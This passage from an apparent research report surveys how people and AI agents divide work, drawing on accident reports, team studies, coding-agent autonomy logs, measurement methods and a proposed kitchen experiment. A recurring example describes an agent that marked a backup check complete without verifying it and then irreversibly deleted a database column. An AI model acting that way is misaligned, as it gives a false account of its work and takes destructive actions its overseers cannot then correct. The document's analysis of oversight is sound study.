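Accident reports select failures, and investigators rarely write about a flight on which the copilots divided the work just as vaguely but landed safely. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but supervisors seldom reviewed the videos of their operators, so nobody knows how often an operator looked away without consequences or looked up in time to correct the car. The crash alone is not enough to work out how dangerous a given way of dividing the work is.

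The BEA partly made up for this by looking at earlier incidents in which crews lost their speed readings. Those crews also tended not to use the emergency procedure, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. These responses were therefore not unique to the Air France 447 crew and can't explain the crash by themselves.

After an accident, investigators also have to reconstruct what people believed. The Air France recorders preserved about 1,300 measurements and two hours of cockpit sound, yet the BEA still offered five possible reasons why the pilot kept raising the nose. The recorders hadn't stored the speed shown on the right-hand display, the one in front of him. In Tempe, the operator survived and told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no alerts and no entries. When the NTSB attributes a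 crash to "overreliance", it is inferring a state of mind, mostly from where someone looked and what they didn't do.

### Three teams with shared files

Field researchers can ask people what they believe while the work is still going on. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied three groups working with AI agents to find out why people and agents who can all read the same files still end up with different ideas of what they are doing. The lab published the results in November 2026 as *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*.

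The first group was a small, scattered scientific team working with large biological datasets. The study followed four of its members from March to June 2026, through interviews, five observed working sessions and some of their chat transcripts. The team kept notes, slides, data definitions and earlier work in a repository called Common Context, which both people and agents could read.

Before an analysis, the team often used a "question loop", in which the agent asked structured questions one at a time and the members discussed each one until they agreed on an answer. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question. They had been working together without noticing the difference. A human colleague might have guessed what they meant and carried on, so the agent's need for explicit answers was useful here.

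The answers went into a specification, a text file that gave the agent the study's background and the team's earlier decisions, but much of the discussion was left out. The software was designed for one user, so one person typed while the others talked, and the others' objections and reasons were often lost. People who later received code written by an agent could see what it did but often not why. This mattered because checking a single result could require several specialists, each of whom knew only part of the background.

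The second group was a machine-learning research team that planned its work in quarterly objectives and two-week sprints. Seven of its members took part in a workshop and interviews. They said that everyone sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success, and that they often found out only at the next meeting. Agents added to the problem by producing more code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team had made and what any one member understood.

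The third case was the researchers' own repository, the Assembly, which they used from March to October 2026. They wrote their goals in files that agents consulted first when planning work. People changed their minds in meetings and while editing drafts but didn't update the files, so an agent could follow a written goal perfectly and still produce something that nobody wanted any more. The repository did contain transcripts of the meetings, but there were 186 of them, and it was hard to know which ones an agent had taken into account. Most of the team's conversations with agents weren't in the repository.

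A file can preserve a goal's wording without showing whether the goal still holds. Lindley and colleagues call this kind of status a "coordination property". In their example, a team wrote down the purpose of a meeting with an engineering group, and an agent used the file to prepare a presentation. Soon after the meeting, the purpose was out of date, but the file's wording had not changed. Other coordination properties include whether everyone accepts a plan and whether someone has verified a piece of evidence, and team members may disagree about both.

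More documentation therefore solves only part of the problem. Lindley and colleagues cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that giving agents files of background information made them more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

Lindley and colleagues propose a framework with four stages: people and agents build a basis for acting together, act on it, diverge in their understanding, and rebuild it. Rebuilding constantly would be exhausting, so they suggest concentrating it at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Deleting the database column was such a moment. The engineer's remark that backups run nightly may well have been true when she made it, but the agent still treated it as proof after the backups had begun to fail.

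As Lindley and colleagues state, the three cases illustrate the framework but do not test it. The researchers drew the framework partly from these cases, so it naturally fits them. The groups were small, one consisted of the researchers themselves, and AI tools were used to help analyse the interviews. Nobody has yet used the framework to predict when a team will run into trouble, or shown that rebuilding at consequential moments prevents it.

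### How seldom language models check

The question loops worked because the team had set up the agent to ask. Language models do less of this without such a setup. Shaikh and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Lindley and colleagues, had models write the next turn in existing conversations. The models' turns contained fewer "grounding acts" than people's, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, and seemed to be written as if everyone already understood each other.

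Newer studies by Dombi and colleagues (2025) and Poelitz and colleagues (2026) report similar results. Models can fail to ask clarifying questions and don't always state their assumptions. They may also clear up an ambiguous phrase but miss a deeper disagreement about the task. For example, an agent might ask which of two columns called "status" the engineer wants to delete, but not whether other programs still use that column.

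People contribute to the problem too. Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that people give AI models little feedback, and that this feedback is often poor.

### What makes people silence an agent

Quiz players have a strong incentive to correct a partner, because a wrong answer counts against them immediately. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, worked with 16 AI agents over 24 games. The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

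In the first part of each round, a moderator read a question whose clues became easier, and any person or agent could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned ten points and a bonus question. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and shut all its members out of the question. To guard against wrong interruptions, teams could mute an agent, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game, but they still saw its suggestions on bonus questions.

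An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team let it answer alone. Teams also muted agents up to 30 percent more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where agents did badly. A single mistake could be enough for a team to want an agent muted. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka", giving its confidence as 90 percent. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

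Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The researchers estimated that these teams gained 79 percent of what they could have with perfect foresight. But only 9 percent of mutings came at the best moment, while 73 percent came too late and 18 percent came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions.

The paper also reports that teams muted agents an average of 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit those figures. Even if every late muting had been exactly on time, the average would be only about 1.8 questions early (0.18 × 9.8). The general finding that teams usually waited too long, and occasionally gave up on an agent far too soon, is more believable than that average.

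On bonus questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change their answer. Their first answers were right 43 percent of the time and their final answers 82 percent. When the players had a real choice to make and revised their answer, the most common reason was that the two agents agreed (about 55 percent of cases), followed by the players' own knowledge (about a third). They cited an explanation in only about 4 percent of cases and a confidence score in about 2 percent.

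Agreement could also mislead the players, as it misled the engineer and her agent. In 31 cases, one agent repeated the players' wrong answer while the other gave the right one. The players missed the right answer in 64.5 percent of these cases.

The tournaments are good evidence of what skilled people do when they have something to lose, but the researchers didn't vary the agents' accuracy or explanations. A team that muted an agent after two mistakes on music questions may have been reacting to the mistakes, to the topic or to both. The agent also couldn't object to being muted or offer to answer only the literature questions. And the players learned within a minute whether their agent was right, which most engineers don't.

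### What logs of coding agents record

Some of the largest records of people handing work to agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can also let it run without asking.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40 percent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article about the study. Experienced users also interrupt more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Both rates can rise together because users who stop approving each step can no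 longer block a bad one by refusing it, and have to interrupt the agent instead.

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The rise could also reflect a change in who was still using the agent. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably given up long before that point, which would raise the average rate of automatic approval even if nobody who stayed had come to trust the agent more.

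The agent also hands decisions back to people by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it does this more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the same notes. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a company's summary of the study, lists the most common reasons why the agent stops and why people interrupt it.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
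|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | The agent seemed stuck or slow | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Claude Code's frequent questions contrast with the finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models seldom check for understanding. Their study tested older models on ordinary conversation, while Anthropic trains Claude Code to ask when it is uncertain. Only about one in eight of Claude Code's stops was to clarify a vague request, so the frequent stops don't show that it often checked what the person meant. The most common reason people interrupted it also suggests that it had often gone ahead without information it needed.

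A developer who approves an agent's actions automatically may still be supervising it. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), whose work Lindley and colleagues describe, distinguish four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it as it happens and reviewing the result. A count of approvals and interruptions mostly captures the third. If the engineer had given the agent access only to a copy of the database and planned to inspect the result in the morning, she could have approved everything automatically and still had good control. Her log would look the same as that of someone who had stopped paying attention.

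Manual approval is just as ambiguous, because people can start approving requests out of habit, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A log records the same click whether the engineer studied the command for a minute or just wanted to dismiss the message.

Logs therefore show handovers much better than they show beliefs. A log of that Tuesday would show that the engineer sent her message, the agent decided to run the script at eleven, and nobody interrupted it. It might also include the plan in which the agent had marked the backup check complete. But the engineer never typed that she thought the agent had checked the backup, and the agent never asked. Until the three programs failed, the delegation would have looked successful in the log.

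## How to observe people and agents dividing tasks in real time

A division of tasks can look sensible when planned and fail once people start working. Feigh and Pritchett argued in 2014 that many important features of a function allocation appear only in detailed simulation or actual operation, especially when the tasks are closely linked. Suppose a pilot steers by hand while an automatic system controls the throttle. The two jobs look separate, but when the system changes the aircraft's speed, the nose rises or falls and the pilot has to correct it.

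Feigh and Pritchett set five requirements for an effective allocation:

1. Each party can perform every task it receives.
2. Each party can perform all of its tasks together, including the teamwork.
3. The division needs only a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The division suits the way the work changes over time.
5. Designers choose it deliberately, preferably before they build the technology.

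A designer can check individual skills against a list, but workload, teamwork and timing are much harder to judge in advance. For example, automation may reduce a flight crew's average workload but still overload them for two minutes. If an air traffic controller changes the route, the crew may have to reprogram the autopilot, reply to the controller and find new charts all at once. Feigh and Pritchett also warn that reassigning tasks during the work makes it less predictable, so an observer needs to record how each change affects the people involved.

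### What each measure captures

In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish a team's potential before it starts, its behavior while working, and its results at the end. In their example, two robots both finish a course in five minutes. If one has twice the other's top speed, it probably made some bad choices on the way, but you couldn't tell that from the finishing times alone. Similarly, you can't tell from a team's final score whether its members agreed on who would do what.

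| Measure | What it captures | Disturbance to the work | Time to a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the task to ask questions | What a person knows at that moment | High | Seconds |
| Ratings | How a person judges workload, trust or teamwork | Low for one question, high for a long form | Seconds to minutes |
| Concept comparison | How a person organises knowledge of the task and team | High during work, so better before or after | Minutes |
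| Coding of messages | Proposals, answers and agreements | None | Hours by hand, less with software |
| Action logs | Who did what, and when | None | Almost immediate |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looked | Low | Almost immediate |
| Physiology | Signs of effort or stress | Low, apart from wearing sensors | Seconds to minutes |

Freezing the task is the most direct way to measure what someone knows. In the Army aviator experiment, Vogl and colleagues stopped the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanked the screen and asked about all three levels of situation awareness. For example, they asked which warning lights were on and how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. The program scored each answer against the true state of the simulation.

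*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, identified 38 measurement tools. The best-known freezing technique had the most extensive evidence of validity but raised concerns about usability. For example, it can't be used during a real flight, which can't be paused. Researchers can instead ask questions while the work continues and time the answers. Endsley (2021) compares the two approaches in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. Endsley also developed the freezing technique, so comparisons by other researchers would be useful.

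The most useful question about the division of tasks is who has a given task now. Asking it can remind people of that task, so a researcher could weaken this effect by asking about several tasks at once, most of which are going well.

Ratings take less time. The aviators rated their workload from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds, and the prompt disappeared if they didn't answer within ten seconds. The program also recorded missed prompts, which is sensible because someone too busy to answer may be the one whose workload matters most. A longer questionnaire with six scales would have interrupted the aviators too much, so they filled it in after each ten-minute block. Neither kind of rating can show whether a person is right about who has a task.

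Concept comparison gives a better picture of lasting knowledge, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) found it a better guide to teamwork than rating scales. But comparing every pair of concepts is slow. A set of n concepts has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten concepts require 45 comparisons and 20 require 190. At five seconds per comparison, these take about four minutes and 16 minutes, far too long in the middle of a job.

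Researchers can study messages and logs without interrupting anyone. In a small experiment by Johnson and colleagues, twelve people worked in teams of various sizes to collect coloured blocks in a set order, and could talk freely. About 60 percent of their messages described where blocks were or how the work was going. When the order became more complicated, they relied less on messages that assigned tasks and more on progress updates. A coder who counted only explicit proposals might therefore have missed much of the coordination. For example, teammates who hear "I've got the red one" know to leave the red block alone, even though the message doesn't explicitly assign a task.

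Action logs can reveal confusion that nobody mentions. If two players carry blocks of the same colour when the team needs only one, at least one of them is probably wasting effort. In a physical workplace, a camera can supply similar information. The system in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a person's hands move with nearby objects. If the person picks up a screwdriver that belongs in a drawer, the robot temporarily avoids every task involving the screwdriver or the drawer. The log can include the pickup as an unspoken claim to a task.

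Eye trackers and heart sensors produce far more data, but it is harder to interpret. In the aviator experiment, Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload. Pupils usually widen with mental effort, yet the aviators' pupils were only 5 to 6 percent wider than at rest with the transparent display, compared with 8 to 10 percent with the opaque one. Differences between individuals were about as large as those averages. Pupils also respond to light, so the researchers had taken resting measurements with both displays. Wachs, Yu and their colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Physiological measurements of situation awareness* because it was unclear which bodily signals respond to changes in awareness. At best, such a signal might show that someone is struggling, but not that they think the agent is responsible for the backup check.

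*State of Science*, a review of research on teamwork, recommends combining people's own reports, observers' ratings, measures tied to particular events and automatic recordings. To observe negotiation, it seems reasonable to record messages and actions continuously and ask a few short questions after tasks change hands. Eye tracking is worth adding if the study depends on whether someone saw a particular display. Physiological measures seem the easiest to leave out.

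### What the test environments permit

Researchers can observe a refusal only if the test environment allows one, and a surprising number of popular environments do not.

| Environment | Can the person refuse a task? | Can the agent refuse? | Can they renegotiate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World for Teams, in the autonomy experiment | The agent makes no requests | No | The person can give new orders at some levels of autonomy |
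| Air traffic control testbed | No described way | No | A scheduler can reassign tasks |
| ASIST in Minecraft | People can ignore the agent's advice | It only advises, so it has no tasks | People can with each other |
| Overcooked with dialogue | Only by doing something else | Only by doing something else | No |
| Aviation task battery, voluntary version | Yes | No | The person can change the division, but not discuss it |

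In Blocks World for Teams, people and agents search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in order. Players can see only the room they are in, so they need to tell each other what they find. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) point out in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* that players can send only predefined messages and could usually finish without cooperating, though less efficiently. Researchers can change the messages, so they could fairly easily add ones for proposing, refusing and amending.

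Johnson and colleagues used this environment to test whether more autonomy makes an agent a better partner. Each of 24 students worked with an agent at four levels of autonomy, from one where the student controlled every action to one where the agent made every decision. As autonomy increased, students gave fewer orders but felt less aware of what the agent was doing. Finishing times did not differ significantly (p = .20). The researchers note that 83 percent of students were not fastest at the highest level, but with four levels, chance alone would give 75 percent. The logs provide stronger evidence, showing that at the highest level the agent blocked students at doorways much more often and the two partners were more likely to be holding the same colour.

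*A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies between Air Traffic Controllers and Automated Agents* (Schurr, Good and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulation of ground traffic at Dallas/Fort Worth airport. A scheduler divided the work between a controller and automation, planning in short time slots. It weighed the cost and quality of each assignment against lateness and the disruption of reassigning a task. Researchers playing the pilots introduced problems, such as repeating an instruction incorrectly or reaching the departure queue without the aircraft's weight figures.

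Problems like these are a good way to make people reconsider who does what. But the study describes no way for the controller to turn down a task, so the scheduler would probably have recorded a refusal only as late work. The pilot had only eight trials, too few to support its favourable early results for dynamic allocation.

The most elaborate of these environments came from ASIST, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Asiala and colleagues report a study in which 113 teams of three searched a collapsed building in Minecraft. A medic treated victims, an engineer cleared rubble and a transporter moved the injured. Waking a critically injured victim took the medic and one other player. New rubble could fall or the maps could lose their signal partway through, which might force the players to change plans.

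Each trial began with two minutes of planning, followed by 15 minutes of play, according to *TRIBE* (2026), an analysis of the teams' conversations. A researcher can therefore compare how people agreed to divide the tasks with how they actually divided them. The programme's software also measured aspects of teamwork throughout the trials without interrupting anyone, as *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) describes.

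However, the AI agents in that study only gave advice. A later version about bomb disposal let people answer the agent with preset replies, but the agent had no task of its own to trade. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises another problem. The agents were supposed to reason about what people knew and intended, but the situations could be resolved without that reasoning. A better task would give each party information that the other needs and make it hard to succeed by following a simple rule.

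Overcooked is faster and easier to learn, and a new order can change the best division of tasks within seconds. Groholski and colleagues give the example of two human cooks making a salad when a burger order arrives. One takes the burger and leaves the salad to the other. The researchers' own agents can't negotiate a swap like this.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents free tools that make it easier to run experiments with people and agents in a web browser, including waiting rooms, surveys and data collection. McDonald and Gonzalez note that research on human-AI teams often relies on surveys, simple rule-based systems or people secretly posing as the AI. Using a hidden person may be fine for studying how people react to an agent, but it leaves the researcher with no stored model to inspect.

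The voluntary version of the aviation task battery lets the aviator choose which tasks to keep. But if she keeps one she is doing badly, the system can't object or offer to take a different one.

Merlo and colleagues argue that constant requests to accept or reject tasks interrupt the work and become tedious. Their system instead lets the person start any available step without asking, and the robot adapts.

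This gives people a lot of freedom, but the robot can still override them. It multiplies several costs for each step and chooses the step with the lowest result above zero. If someone has asked to do a step herself, the robot multiplies that step's cost by 100. If she then does it wrong, the robot also multiplies the cost by 0.001. Leaving distance aside, the result is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which is lower than the cost of 1 for a step nobody has asked for. The robot may therefore redo a step she wanted to keep, without asking her first.

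### Coding a conversation about a package

MICoBot, the household robot that can discuss who does what, comes closer to full negotiation than any environment in the table. Yu and colleagues published a conversation in which the robot needs someone to open a package. The table labels each turn of that conversation using the five steps of a negotiation: raising the assignment, answering, passing the task, registering the change and checking the result.

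| Turn | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot asks the person to open the package with the scissors on the coffee table | Raises the assignment |
| 2 | The person replies that there are no scissors there | Answers, without accepting or refusing |
| 3 | The robot offers to bring the scissors if the person opens the package | Raises an amended assignment |
| 4 | The person wants the robot to bring the scissors and open the package | Answers with an amendment |
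| 5 | The robot agrees to bring the scissors but explains that it can't open the package | Answers, accepting one task and refusing the other |
| 6 | The person agrees to open it if the robot brings the scissors | Answers, accepting on a condition |
| 7 | The robot repeats who will do what | Registers the change |
| 8 | The robot brings the scissors | Meets the condition, so the opening passes to the person |
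| 9 | The person thanks the robot for the scissors | Checks the result of the fetching |
| 10 | The robot asks the person to open the package and put it on the coffee table | Raises the assignment again, with an addition |
| 11 | The person agrees | Answers and registers |
| 12 | The person opens the package | Performs the task |

The published exchange ends without anyone checking the opened package. It also shows that counting acceptances can mislead, because the person twice agrees to open the package, in turns 6 and 11, but the task changes hands only once. Turn 10 might be a reminder, a signal that the scissors are ready, or evidence that the robot hasn't kept track of the agreement.

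Some of these labels are debatable, particularly the one for turn 2, which another coder might count as a refusal. Two people should therefore code each conversation separately and calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 10 of the 12 turns and would agree on a quarter by chance, κ (kappa) is (0.83 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

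The person's idea of the robot's abilities seems to change after turn 5. In turn 4 the person suggests that the robot use the scissors, which makes sense if they think it can. Once the robot explains that it can't, they offer to do the job.

But Yu and colleagues present this as a conversation with a reluctant user. The person may have suspected all along that the robot couldn't handle scissors, and preferred not to get involved. Or they may have still believed that it could, and given in to be polite. The difference matters because an accurate explanation corrects a false belief, whereas a reluctant person may only need a better offer. Asking the person "Could this robot open the package?" before and after turn 5 would help to distinguish these cases.

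The transcript also doesn't show why the robot first mentioned scissors on the table, although its plan included a separate step for bringing them there. Beside each turn, the researchers could have printed the robot's changing estimates of the person's willingness to help. The transcript doesn't include times either, and it doesn't show whom the person would have blamed if the scissors had damaged something inside the package.

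### The minimum a study needs

These gaps suggest seven conditions for a study that sets out to observe negotiation:

1. Both parties can refuse without ending the session, unlike in MICoBot's trials. The agent also needs honest grounds for refusing, such as a full task list.
2. The researchers know what each party can do. They should test the agent on every kind of task beforehand, and the person too, or they can't tell whether either has an accurate model of the other.
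3. Something happens that makes the current division worse. Otherwise people may settle on an arrangement in the first minute and never discuss it again.
4. Every proposal, answer and action has a time on the same clock. A handover that comes before its acceptance is very different from one that comes after, and clocks a few seconds apart could reverse the order.
5. The researchers take repeated readings of both parties' models, including the agent's stored records. A single reading at the end can't show which belief changed first.
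6. The study records whom the instructions hold responsible for each task and whom the person thinks is responsible.
7. Sessions are long enough for habits to form, and preferably take place on several days.

Experiments seldom meet the last condition. MICoBot's trials lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and the aviators spent ten minutes with each version of their system. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies and found that few dealt with how teams form or how they improve over the long term. An engineer might take weeks to develop the habit of assuming that the agent has checked the backup.

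The conditions also conflict. Frequent questions measure people's beliefs better but make natural habits less likely, and testing every ability is only practical if the task is fairly simple. It is probably best to decide first which behavior would count as evidence, then build the task around it. Asiala and colleagues describe MazeWorld, a game whose developers worked this way but abandoned it before it was finished.

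### A proposed experiment

A study that meets these conditions could use a simulated kitchen in a web browser. The design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers.

Each of 128 people would work with the same software agent for four half-hour sessions over two weeks. The person and the agent would each see only their own half of the kitchen. The researchers would first test the agent on every job. They might find, for example, that it chops correctly 95 percent of the time but plates correctly only 60 percent. They would also measure each person's skills in a practice round.

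The experiment would vary two things, making four groups of 32.

- **Negotiation.** In half the groups, either party could propose, accept, refuse or amend who does a job. In the others, a program would assign the jobs, copying a division that a person in a negotiating group had reached. The two would then have the same division on paper and differ in whether they had negotiated it.
- **Explanation.** In half the groups, the agent would mention its relevant ability or workload when a job came up, such as "I drop four plates in ten." In the others it would deal with the job without this information.

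Every few minutes, a stove would break or an urgent order would arrive. Before the third session, an update would make the agent noticeably worse at chopping. People would know about the update but not what it had changed, which would test whether they kept relying on an old habit. The person would be accountable for every order with an allergy warning, even if the agent cooked it, and would say after each session who should answer for any mistakes.

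The main outcome would be the number of jobs neglected or duplicated. The program could count a job as neglected if neither party started it within 30 seconds even though at least one was free. Total orders served would be a secondary outcome, because it also depends on how fast people can use a keyboard.

Three times a session, the game would pause briefly after an order. The person would say who had each of several jobs and how likely the agent was to do one of them correctly. At the same moment, the program would save the agent's record of who had those jobs and its estimate of whether the person would finish one on time. The researchers could score both parties' predictions in the same way:

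error = (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If someone gives the agent a 90 percent chance of success and it fails, the error is 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a prediction of 60 percent. Always answering 50 percent gives an error of 0.25 whether the agent succeeds or fails.

Half the people in each group would answer the questions in every session, and the other half only in the last, to test whether the questions themselves change behavior.

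The sample should be large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of either negotiation or explanation. By the earlier rule of 16 ÷ d² people per group, detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 64 people on each side of a comparison, or 128 in total. Testing whether explanations help more when people can negotiate would take about four times as many, even if that difference were just as large. With 128 people, the sessions would total 256 hours, which is expensive but feasible online.

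If explanations improved people's predictions but just as many jobs were neglected, a better mental model would not have been enough to improve the division of work. If negotiation reduced the number of neglected jobs without improving predictions, the exchange itself may have helped, perhaps because people are more likely to remember a job they have accepted. The researchers should run a small pilot first to check whether people are willing to refuse the cartoon cook's requests, since they may be too polite to do so.

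A kitchen game can't reproduce the consequences of deleting a company's data, and two weeks may be too short for some habits to form. Researchers could follow up with a field study, asking a few of the same questions when an agent is about to take an action that is hard to undo.

### The privacy cost

Recording a negotiation in this much detail also reveals a lot about the people involved. Heart data can reveal health problems, and gaze data can show how often someone looks away from work. Messages may include colleagues who never agreed to take part. Asiala and colleagues say the video, sound and surveys in the ASIST recordings are open to the public. The data also include measures of participants' anger and anxiety, according to *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*. Volunteers in a game may accept this, but employees have more reason to worry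 about who will see such records and may find it hard to refuse to be recorded.

Researchers can often collect less data. *TRIBE* analyses only the part of the logs that transcribes what teams said. A study could keep the time and type of each proposal, delete the audio after transcription, and replace video of participants' eyes with a record of whether they looked at the backup page. Participants should be able to pause the recording, and their managers should not have access to individual results.

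Removing names may not conceal identities in a small team, where everyone knows which engineer works with the database. It also wouldn't remove the effect of being watched. An employee who thinks her manager might count her refusals will probably refuse less often, and the researchers could mistake her caution for agreement.
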